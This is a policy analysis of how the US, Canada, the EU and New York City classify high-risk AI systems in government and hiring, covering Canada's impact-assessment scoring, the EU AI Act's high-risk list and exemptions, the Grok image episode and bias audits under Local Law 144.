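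Dates and work records would help distinguish a genuine downgrade from avoidance. If an agency redesigned its review process in January and removed the label in March, the downgrade looks genuine. Avoidance is more likely if it removed the label the week before the deadline and staff kept working exactly as before. Logs could show whether officials opened the original documents and how long they spent on them. Two agencies that use the same product in the same way should reach the same classification or be able to explain the difference.

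The rate at which officials agree with the AI is a weak measure of whether they catch its errors. If the software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 files, an official who agrees with it 97% of the time overturns 30 results. Those could be 30 of the 50 errors, or they could be 30 correct results, which would leave every error in place and add 30 more. To find out, an agency could insert some files with known errors and count how many the official catches. It could also give the same files to a second official who does not see the AI's output, and compare the decisions. OPM recommends revisiting a classification if audits show that human review is not working as documented, but it does not require either test.

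Outside reviewers could check the labels in a similar way, by taking a random sample of high-impact and downgraded uses, hiding the agency's decisions and classifying each use again. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, whereas avoidance would leave too many dangerous systems in the downgraded group. Reviewers would currently struggle to get enough information, because OMB requires agencies to report on testing, appeals and monitoring only for deployed uses that they call high impact. An agency that removes the label therefore no longer has to publish much of the evidence needed to check that decision.

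## Canada's points system for automated decisions

Canadian federal departments also rate their own systems, but they have less freedom than US agencies, whose officials judge whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision. A Canadian official fills in a fixed questionnaire that produces a score, and the department publishes the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, introduced these requirements in 2019 with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

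The directive covers systems that make or support decisions affecting a client's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a visa. The department must complete the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before putting it into use.

### Interests and impact levels

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide updated in May 2026, the assessment covers the rights, health and economic interests of individuals and communities, and the sustainability of ecosystems. This list mainly concerns people and, unlike NIST's three groups of harm, has no category for losses to the organisation that uses the system.

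The score puts each system in one of four levels. The table shows each level's current score range, along with its description and some of its duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | No notice or expert review; the system may decide alone |
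| II | Moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Notice to clients and expert review; the system may decide alone |
| III | High | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision; the department's top official approves the system |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision; the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves the system |

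Each level comes with a description of its typical effects, but points determine the level. A department answers one question about whether the effects are reversible and another about how long they last, and these answers add points like any others. A system that causes irreversible harm can therefore end up below Level IV.

### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

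| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning the steps the department takes to manage the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 62, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. With R for the raw score and M for the mitigation score, the final score S is:

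S = 0.85R if M ≥ 62, and S = R if M < 62

Dividing S by 169 gives the percentage that sets the level.

The deduction can move a system down a level. A system with a raw score of 95 (56%) is in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 81 (48%), which puts it in Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. With 61 points, it stays in Level III. At the design stage, the department can earn mitigation points for measures it has only planned, but it must answer the questions again before launch.

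### A published example from employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rates a model that sorts employment insurance claims. When new information arrives about a past claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these cases come in each year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases marked "no change" so that officers could work on the others.

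The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. The 2024 edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* guide gives maximums that fit this version: 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The model scored 30 risk points, or 23.8%, which put it in Level I. It earned 29 mitigation points, or 63%, so it got no deduction. The 30 risk points came from these questions:

| Subject of the questions | Points |
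|---|---|
| Effects on claimants: reversibility, duration, rights, equality, health and money | 6 |
| Use of claimants' personal information | 6 |
| Sources, control and security of the data, and links to other computer systems | 12 |
| Type of decision, degree of automation and consequences of not using the system | 5 |
| Effects on the environment | 1 |

The department gave the mildest answer, which still adds one point, to each of the six questions about effects on claimants. It rated the effect on their economic interests as "little to no impact". In its explanation, it described the worst case as the model marking a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed a higher benefit. The claimant would then lose money, in an amount that depends on the claim, but the department gave no figure.

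The department also reported that the model was 90% accurate at spotting unchanged claims. This could mean the model finds 90% of unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged are in fact unchanged. On the second reading, 10,000 of every 100,000 closed cases would be wrong. Some of those errors would favour the claimant, because the department would miss an overpayment.

As safeguards, staff would check a random sample of the closed cases, and an officer would do the recalculation if a claimant asked about the file. But at Level I the department did not have to tell claimants it was using the model, and a claimant who didn't know a recalculation was due would have little reason to ask.

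### How two answers change the level

The department answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. Both answers are debatable for a programme that supports people who have lost their jobs. Each "yes" would have added three points, as it did in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which used the same version of the assessment to rate an assistant for staff who fix public servants' pay problems.

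If both answers had been changed, the insurance model would have scored 36 points, or 28.6%, and moved to Level II. The department would then have had to notify claimants and get an expert review. Changing just one answer would have been enough, since 33 points is 26.2%.

Changing the answers about harm to claimants would have had less effect. In the pay assessment, a "moderate" effect on health earned two points instead of one, as did rating harm "likely reversible" instead of "reversible". If the insurance department had called the economic effect moderate and the harm only likely reversible, its score would have risen to 32 points, or 25.4%, which falls in a gap between the published ranges for Levels I and II. By contrast, taking data from an internet-connected device would alone have added four points and put the model in Level II.

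### What a single total hides

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out a longer questionnaire with the same sections as the current one. Many of its questions are about affected people, including whether the department serves disadvantaged groups, which clients will suffer the most serious effects, and how badly the system could harm people it wrongly includes or overlooks. The last question, which had no equivalent in the older version, directly addresses the main danger of the insurance model.

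Other questions about the project or the department cover whether the project needs new legal authority, who built the software, whether it connects to other systems and whether the subject attracts lawsuits or public scrutiny. Litigation and scrutiny are mostly risks to the department, similar to what Power calls secondary risk, so the score includes institutional losses even though they are not on the official list of interests. In the older version, litigation and scrutiny added as many points as the clients' vulnerability.

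Technical questions are relevant because a system that combines data from many sources has more ways to go wrong. They partly measure the probability of an error, while the impact questions measure its severity. The basic risk formula multiplies probability by severity, but the Canadian tool adds them. As a result, a complicated system that could do almost no harm still gets all the points for being complicated, whereas multiplication would give it a low score.

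Adding up the points also lets low-risk answers about technology offset severe harm to people. The worst possible answers in the project, decision and impact areas of the current questionnaire total 82 points, or 48.5%, which is still Level II. A real system that used personal data would almost certainly score the few extra points needed for Level III. But to reach Level IV, it would need more than half of the remaining 87 points, all of which are for the system, algorithm and data. A simple program that used one well-kept database to take away people's benefits might not score that many. Australia's Robodebt calculation was about that simple, although it combined data from two agencies.

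Under the official instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it is not cautious for risk questions. A department that has never studied what happens to wrongly refused claimants could get a lower risk score than one that has studied them and found serious harm.

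### Systems that need an assessment

On 28 November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions.

Comparing the number of published assessments with those 409 systems would not show how many departments ignored the directive, which applies only to systems that are in use and that make or support decisions about clients. Of the systems on the register, 39% were in production. Das and colleagues found that 86% were for internal use, but some of these may still need an assessment because internal tools can affect the public. The insurance model needed one, although officers use it internally. The register fields that Das and colleagues list include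 a system's developer, data sources and status but not its impact level, so someone looking for missing assessments would have to check the entries one at a time.

Das and colleagues also conclude that the register leaves out much of what people would need to challenge a decision. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and many do not mention errors or uncertainty. A published impact assessment is more useful for challenging a decision because it at least includes the department's reasons. But *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised an earlier Canadian assessment for opening with subjective yes/no questions that left no room for explanation. The 2025 questionnaire requires written reasons for many more answers.

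The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reports that an internal government review found the directive too narrow. The directive did not cover hiring and promotion inside government, or algorithms that only choose what information officials see. The government has since closed at least part of this gap. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive now covers people who work for the government, and any system that supports a decision "at any point in the decision-making process", even if an officer makes the final decision.

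### Chinook

The immigration department, IRCC, processes temporary visa applications with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the department's main case system in one place. In a 2020 sample, Chinook made processing 18–30% more efficient. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that Chinook contains no AI or decision-making algorithms and does not assess applications or recommend decisions.

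If that is right, there is a reasonable case for leaving Chinook out. Officers also use email and word processors to reach decisions, and an impact assessment for each of those would be a waste of time. But Chinook also lets officers enter keywords and "indicators" that alert colleagues to a trend, a particular concern, or an application that needs quick treatment, such as one for a wedding. An alert that marks someone's application as a concern could easily influence the officer who reads it. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reported that the tool also has a "decision-maker module".

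Chinook can fall under the directive even though it doesn't use AI. The directive's 2023 text covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including rules-based systems. Under the current guide, a system can be covered even when an officer makes the final decision. On this reading, at least the indicators probably fall under the directive.

IRCC began an impact assessment of Chinook in response to recommendations from Parliament's immigration committee. It expected to finish in autumn 2023, and its February 2024 briefing still gave that date. The department was using the tool by 2020, so any assessment came years late. IRCC reported in *CIMM* (2023) that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had published more assessments than any other federal body. Both statements can be true of a department that left out one of its most widely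 discussed tools, because a count of published assessments doesn't include the systems a department decided not to assess.

Courts have not filled this gap. In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court held that an officer's decision must be reasonable, whether or not the officer used Chinook. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that the applicant in *Raja* lost his argument about Chinook because he had no evidence that it had caused the officer to overlook something important. The courts' approach is sensible for reviewing one decision, but it can't reveal whether an indicator leads officers to refuse too many people. IRCC keeps its keywords confidential to prevent fraud and does not track their use across the department, so applicants would struggle to show such a pattern.

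### Asking the people affected

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, takes a different approach in HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems that its AI committee adopted in November 2024. An assessor first works out which people a system could affect and which of their rights are at stake. The assessor then considers how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is. HUDERIA also includes a process for involving affected people, whose experience can change the assessor's view of the harm. The method is not legally binding, and it does not use a fixed total to decide the result.

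The department consulted its own lawyers, data staff and policy staff about the insurance model, but nobody outside government. It would have been useful to hear from former claimants what a missed underpayment would mean to them and whether they would have known to ask about it. Some might have said they no longer cared about an old claim, which would have supported the department's rating.

The current Canadian questionnaire does more to encourage this. Departments must report whether they consulted the clients who will be most affected and those the system will harm, and explain why if they did not. But consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department gets the full deduction if it earns at least 62 points and no deduction if it earns fewer, however widely it consults. It can therefore get the full deduction without consulting anyone, because the other measures are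 worth 67 points.

An agency can consult people without acting on their answers. Amsterdam consulted its council of benefit recipients about Smart Check and ran the pilot despite the council's opposition. Consultation also takes time, and the people who suffer most may not attend meetings, especially if they are ill, in debt or afraid of the agency.

### A fixed score or open judgement

The main advantage of the Canadian score is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can read the insurance assessment, find the answer on economic harm and work out whether a different answer would change the level. The US inventory rarely gives outsiders enough information to do this. Fixed questions also make it harder for a department to leave out an awkward subject.

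Open judgement is better at recognising harm that a questionnaire's designers did not expect, and it does not require anyone to decide how many data connections equal a lost benefit. But two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same system, and an assessor who wants a low rating has more room to justify one. The Canadian score is also less objective than it looks. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the score relies on self-assessment, and someone has to judge whether an effect is "moderate" or "high" before the tool can add up the points.

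Canada could keep the public score and fix its worst fault by adding a minimum level. If a department rated the effect on anyone's rights, health or income as "very high", the system would go into at least Level III, however few points its technology added. Because that one answer could then determine the level, departments would have a stronger reason to choose "high" instead. Someone outside the project would need to check the answer, preferably after hearing from the people affected.

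## The EU AI Act's high-risk list and what it left out

The European Union classifies AI systems mainly by what their providers intend them to do. Its AI Act lists high-risk uses, and a system built for one of them normally counts as high risk without needing a risk score. The provider must then manage the system's risks, test it, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

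The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the signature date as 8 July 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July.

### Whose harm the Act counts

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, without specifying who suffers it. Later articles indicate whose harm counts. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the rules for exempting a system, extending the high-risk list and managing risk all refer to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider's lost sales or a bank's damaged reputation does not affect the classification.

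Lawmakers judged the probability and severity of harm in advance for whole types of use, so nobody has to estimate them for a particular system in order to classify it. An accurate program for filtering job applications therefore gets the same label as a carelessly built one, and a provider can't escape the label by arguing that its product is unusually safe. The provider estimates its own system's risks later, as part of the risk management that Article 9 requires.

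### Products and listed uses

A system can become high risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the safety law must require a third-party assessment before sale. The 2026 amendment specifies that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers also moved machinery into a separate regime, which is due to have its own AI safety requirements by August 2028. This part of the Act comes from product safety law and is mostly about physical injury, much like ISO/IEC Guide 51.

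Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; deciding promotions and dismissals; monitoring staff |
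| Essential services | Deciding who gets public benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence; predicting reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications; assessing the risk a traveller poses |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges interpret facts and law; influencing how people vote |

In these areas, only the specific uses listed in Annex III count as high risk. The list includes pricing health insurance but not pricing car or home insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a mortgage as an essential service but not a holiday loan, so software that scores mortgage applicants is high risk, while software that scores applicants only for holiday loans is not.

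Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council can block it. The use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider eleven criteria, including how widely the AI is used, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can realistically opt out, and any imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected.

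Two of the criteria are stricter than the rules in earlier cases. In Canada, a department can lower its score by answering that harm is reversible. Under Article 7, the Commission also considers reversibility, but it may not treat an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse. The Commission must also consider whether existing law offers effective redress, excluding claims for damages. That exclusion matters in cases like that of the Wells Fargo borrowers, who were compensated years after they had lost their homes.

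### The exemption for minor tasks

Some programs have a listed use but do very little. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed staff evaluation.
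- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions an official will need.

A listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or financial situation. Most programs that score or rank individuals do this, so many of the systems that could do the most damage stay classified as high risk.

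The European Commission reads the four conditions narrowly, but a provider only has to show what kind of task its system performs, not how much harm it could cause. This makes the exemption easier to check, but a system performing a "narrow" task can still cause serious harm. For example, a program that detects duplicates might discard someone's corrected application because it closely resembles the original.

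The provider decides whether the exemption applies, so this is another form of self-classification. The provider must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the documents and require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

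The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. Providers still have to describe the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why the system meets that condition or list the countries where they have made it available. The European Union said the change would cut costs without weakening protection. The saving looks small, because providers still have to write out their reasoning, and outsiders lose more than providers save. A journalist could learn that a provider considers its benefits program "preparatory" but not why, and would not know which countries' claimants to ask about it.

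### A benefits program under the draft guidelines

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, after an extension, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

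Suppose a city buys a program that sorts applications for housing benefit. It compares each application with past cases and puts applications that look wrong or fraudulent in a separate queue. An official then decides every case.

The program first has to count as AI. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs from the data it receives, and a model trained on past cases clearly does that. Australia's Robodebt formula, which was simple division, probably would not count. The product route doesn't apply, because the program is not part of a regulated product. But Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, and the draft guidelines count housing benefit as one.

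The city's supplier might then claim the exemption by arguing that sorting only prepares for the official's decision. The European Commission rejects that argument in a very similar example, a program that flags sickness benefit applications for a person to check for fraud. A flag can delay or suspend a payment, so it materially influences access to the benefit. The housing program is therefore high risk. It would probably also be profiling applicants, which rules out the exemption in any case.

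The draft guidelines would also settle the case of the Dutch childcare model, which was hard to classify under the US principal basis test. The model would count as high risk simply because a high score delayed the payment.

Small changes to the program can change the result:

| What the program does | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Decides which office should handle an application | Not a listed use |
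| Translates applications | Listed use, but exempt |
| Tells an official the applicant's age | Listed use, but exempt |
| Answers legal questions about a particular applicant's case | High risk |
| Ranks applicants for social housing by urgency | High risk |
| Flags applications for a fraud check | High risk |

The supplier can't avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a person to approve each result. The European Commission requires human oversight of high-risk systems and doesn't exempt them for having it. In the United States, by contrast, an agency can take its hiring software out of the high-impact category if officials review each file properly. The supplier also can't avoid the label by splitting the program into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influenced the decision.

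Some exemptions still depend on human review. The draft guidelines exempt a program that summarises medical reports for a benefits official because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But the provider has to classify the program before selling it, when the provider can't know whether officials will have time to check the reports. If they read only the summaries, someone could lose a benefit because a summary left out a diagnosis, and the program would still have been sold as exempt.

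The list also treats some cases differently even though they look much the same to the people affected. Annex III excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, and the European Commission's draft guidelines would apply that exclusion even if the result may feed into the assessment of whether the applicant can repay. A program that wrongly marks a person as a likely fraudster is therefore high risk at a benefits agency, but generally not at a bank. The draft guidelines also leave tax remission out of the entry on public benefits, because it is not a benefit or service "as such". If a government helped parents with childcare costs through lower taxes, it could use a model much like the Dutch one and that entry would not apply.

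General-purpose chatbots raise a different problem, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. The European Commission would not accept terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if the provider's marketing promoted those uses. A deployer that changes a system's intended purpose can legally become its provider. If the city turned an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking housing applicants, it could take on the provider's duties.

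### When the duties begin

The amendment delayed the start of the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on sale get more time to comply. A private company's hiring program that reaches the market before December 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the unchanged program. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so the supplier of the city in the example could have almost four years from now to meet the requirements.

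The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and some member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. Both problems make it harder for providers to comply. The delay mainly disadvantages the people these systems assess, although data protection and discrimination law still protect them.

### The dispute over risk standards

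Article 9 requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them and keep checking after launch. It gives little technical detail, which European standards bodies are supposed to supply in harmonised standards written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement.

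The Act is concerned with harm to people, whereas ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI and so starts from the organisation's objectives. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued that this difference makes existing international standards a poor basis for complying with the Act, although reusing them would have been quicker.

Whose losses are counted can affect whether fixing a fault seems worthwhile. Suppose a provider finds a 10% chance that its benefits program will wrongly stop 1,000 payments of €3,000 each. Fixing the fault would cost €50,000, but the provider's contract limits what it would owe the agency to €20,000. The provider's expected loss is therefore at most €2,000, far less than the cost of the repair. The claimants' expected loss is €300,000 in missed payments alone, six times the cost of the repair.

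Supporters of the international standards can reasonably reply that an organisation can make protecting rights one of its objectives, and that EU law effectively forces providers to do so. ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard for managing AI within an organisation, also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society. Many companies sell worldwide and would prefer a single risk management system. But a company can satisfy an organisational standard by showing that it has a good process, and still sell a program that discriminates. The Act also requires each high-risk system to be acceptably safe.

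A standard written around people would not remove the provider's interests either. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify to whom. For most listed uses the provider checks its own compliance, and it may well find a 2% rate of wrongly stopped payments more acceptable than the claimants would. Engineers can often test whether a machine guard prevents injuries, but no similar test shows how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and a technical committee is an odd body to decide that.

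European standards bodies are therefore writing their own risk management standard (draft prEN 18228). The Commission requested a set of AI standards in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management. In July 2026 the European Union was still citing the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties.

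### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users had it alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in underwear, bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The estimates cover different periods and use different methods, and neither establishes how many of the people shown had consented.

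None of the eight areas in Annex III covers making images. The nearest, biometrics, covers identifying people, sorting them into categories and recognising emotions. The Commission could not have added image generation, because Article 7 lets it add uses only within the existing areas. The Act's bans on certain practices, which had applied since February 2025, did not cover intimate images either.

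However, the gap in the list did not cause the failure. The high-risk duties had not yet begun in January 2026, so they would not have applied to Grok even if the list had included image generation.

Other laws did apply. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February. Criminal law covers sexual images of children, and a 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without consent. These laws mostly deal with platforms, personal data and the people who share images, and do not generally require the maker of an image generator to show that it is safe before release.

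Lawmakers responded by adding a ban to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

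The ban is narrower than the public estimates might suggest. It covers adult images that show sexual activity or intimate parts, such as genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts. The European Union explicitly excludes realistic, partly nude images that show neither. The campaign group's estimate included people in underwear and swimwear, so many of the 3 million images could fall outside the ban. The ban on use applies only to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. Prosecutors would probably have to use another law against someone who altered a classmate's photograph at home.

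### Harm to society

While the Act was still a proposal, Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, criticised the focus on individual victims. *Beyond the individual* (2021) distinguishes individual harm from collective harm, which affects a group, and societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. If a biased system rejects a job applicant, the applicant suffers individual harm. A campaign that uses AI to manipulate voters also harms citizens it never targeted, because the result affects them too.

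Smuha argues that legal protection that relies on individual complaints will often miss societal harm. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, or the effect on each person may be too small to justify a complaint. If a system changed the votes of 0.5% of 10 million people, those 50,000 votes could decide a close election, but hardly any voter could prove that the system had changed their vote. Smuha compares the problem to pollution and suggests borrowing from environmental law, with public impact assessments, continuous monitoring, and a right to challenge a practice without first proving personal injury.

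The final Act covers more of this than the criticism might suggest. Its stated aims include protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Annex III covers AI intended to influence elections, so the system in the example would be high risk. When deciding whether to add a use, the Commission must consider how many people the AI could harm and whether it affects one group disproportionately. The Act also has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, even if the breach didn't harm them.

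Article 27 comes closest to the environmental model. It requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a listed high-risk system. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. The deployer must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must then notify the national authority.

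Such an assessment could have helped in the Dutch case. The benefits division wrote its data protection assessment only after staff had stopped using the childcare model, whereas Article 27 requires its own assessment before first use. Officials would have had to write down what a wrongly stopped payment could do to a family. They might still have called the risk acceptable, because the deployer writes the assessment itself and needs no one's approval to go ahead.

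Article 27 only partly addresses Smuha's concern. The assessment it requires covers harm to people and groups, so it can reveal collective harm, but deployers don't have to consider effects on society as a whole. Most private employers don't have to do the assessment. It also isn't required for a system that its provider has exempted, so a provider that wrongly exempts a system removes the deployer's assessment too.

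The larger problem is that the list classifies AI by its intended purpose, while harm to society is often a side effect. The entry on elections covers AI that a political consultancy sells to change votes. It probably does not cover AI that a social network uses to keep people scrolling, even though that may influence an election just as much. The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap for the largest platforms.

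It is also unclear whether the Commission could add a use to the high-risk list solely because it harms democracy or the environment. Article 7 requires a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights. Article 1 supports a broad reading because it includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among those rights, but elsewhere the Act refers to the rights "of natural persons", which suggests a narrower one.

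### Certainty and gaps

A list has advantages over an open test. A company can find out which obligations apply to it before it spends money on a product, and the answer should be the same in every member state. Claimants and journalists can read the list too. A benefits agency can't exempt itself by predicting that few people will appeal. A European provider whose program scores benefit claimants also has much less room to dispute whether the program is high risk than a US agency applying the principal basis test.

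A list can cover only the dangers lawmakers have thought of. An open test, such as whether a system is likely to cause serious harm to people, could have covered Grok from the start. But the provider would probably have been the first to apply that test, and it would have had a strong incentive to find its own safeguards adequate, so a broad definition protects people only if someone other than the provider is willing to enforce it.

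The EU could keep the list and let the Commission add uses outside the eight areas when there is strong evidence of serious harm. Parliament and the Council could still block an addition, as they can now. Companies would lose some certainty, but only about uses that had already hurt people or were clearly about to.

Filling a gap outside the eight areas currently requires new legislation. Lawmakers acted unusually fast on Grok. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records amendments in March 2026 and approval of the final text on 16 June, less than six months after the images spread. But the amending bill had been before Parliament since 2025 for other reasons, and the images had caused an international scandal. People harmed by a less visible system could wait much longer if no suitable bill is already before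 Parliament.

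## Hiring software and rejections repeated across employers

Rules on high-risk AI usually address one organisation and one decision at a time. This works poorly for hiring, because job seekers apply to many employers, who often buy screening software from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

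The EU's high-risk list and the US guidance on federal résumé screening both cover hiring. New York City and Colorado have also written person-centred rules, which apply to private employers.

### Which tools New York City's law covers

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, allows employers to use a covered tool to hire or promote people only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law under rules that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

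The text of New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that DCWP's rules limit this phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
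- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by giving a third of the weight each to a software score, their years of experience and a recruiter's opinion of their CV. The score doesn't outweigh the other criteria, so the law probably doesn't cover the tool, even though the score will often decide who gets an interview. If the employer raised the score's weight to 34% and cut the others to 33% each, the law would apply.

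The employer sets these weights and decides whether they match what its recruiters actually do. It is again classifying its own software, under a narrower test than the principal basis test that applies to US federal agencies.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

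where the selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share who score above the median.

Software from pymetrics, a vendor that assessed applicants through online games, recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90. This passes the four-fifths rule, under which US enforcement agencies use 0.8 as a rough threshold for investigating possible discrimination.

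Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it would risk a discrimination lawsuit. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity but need not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

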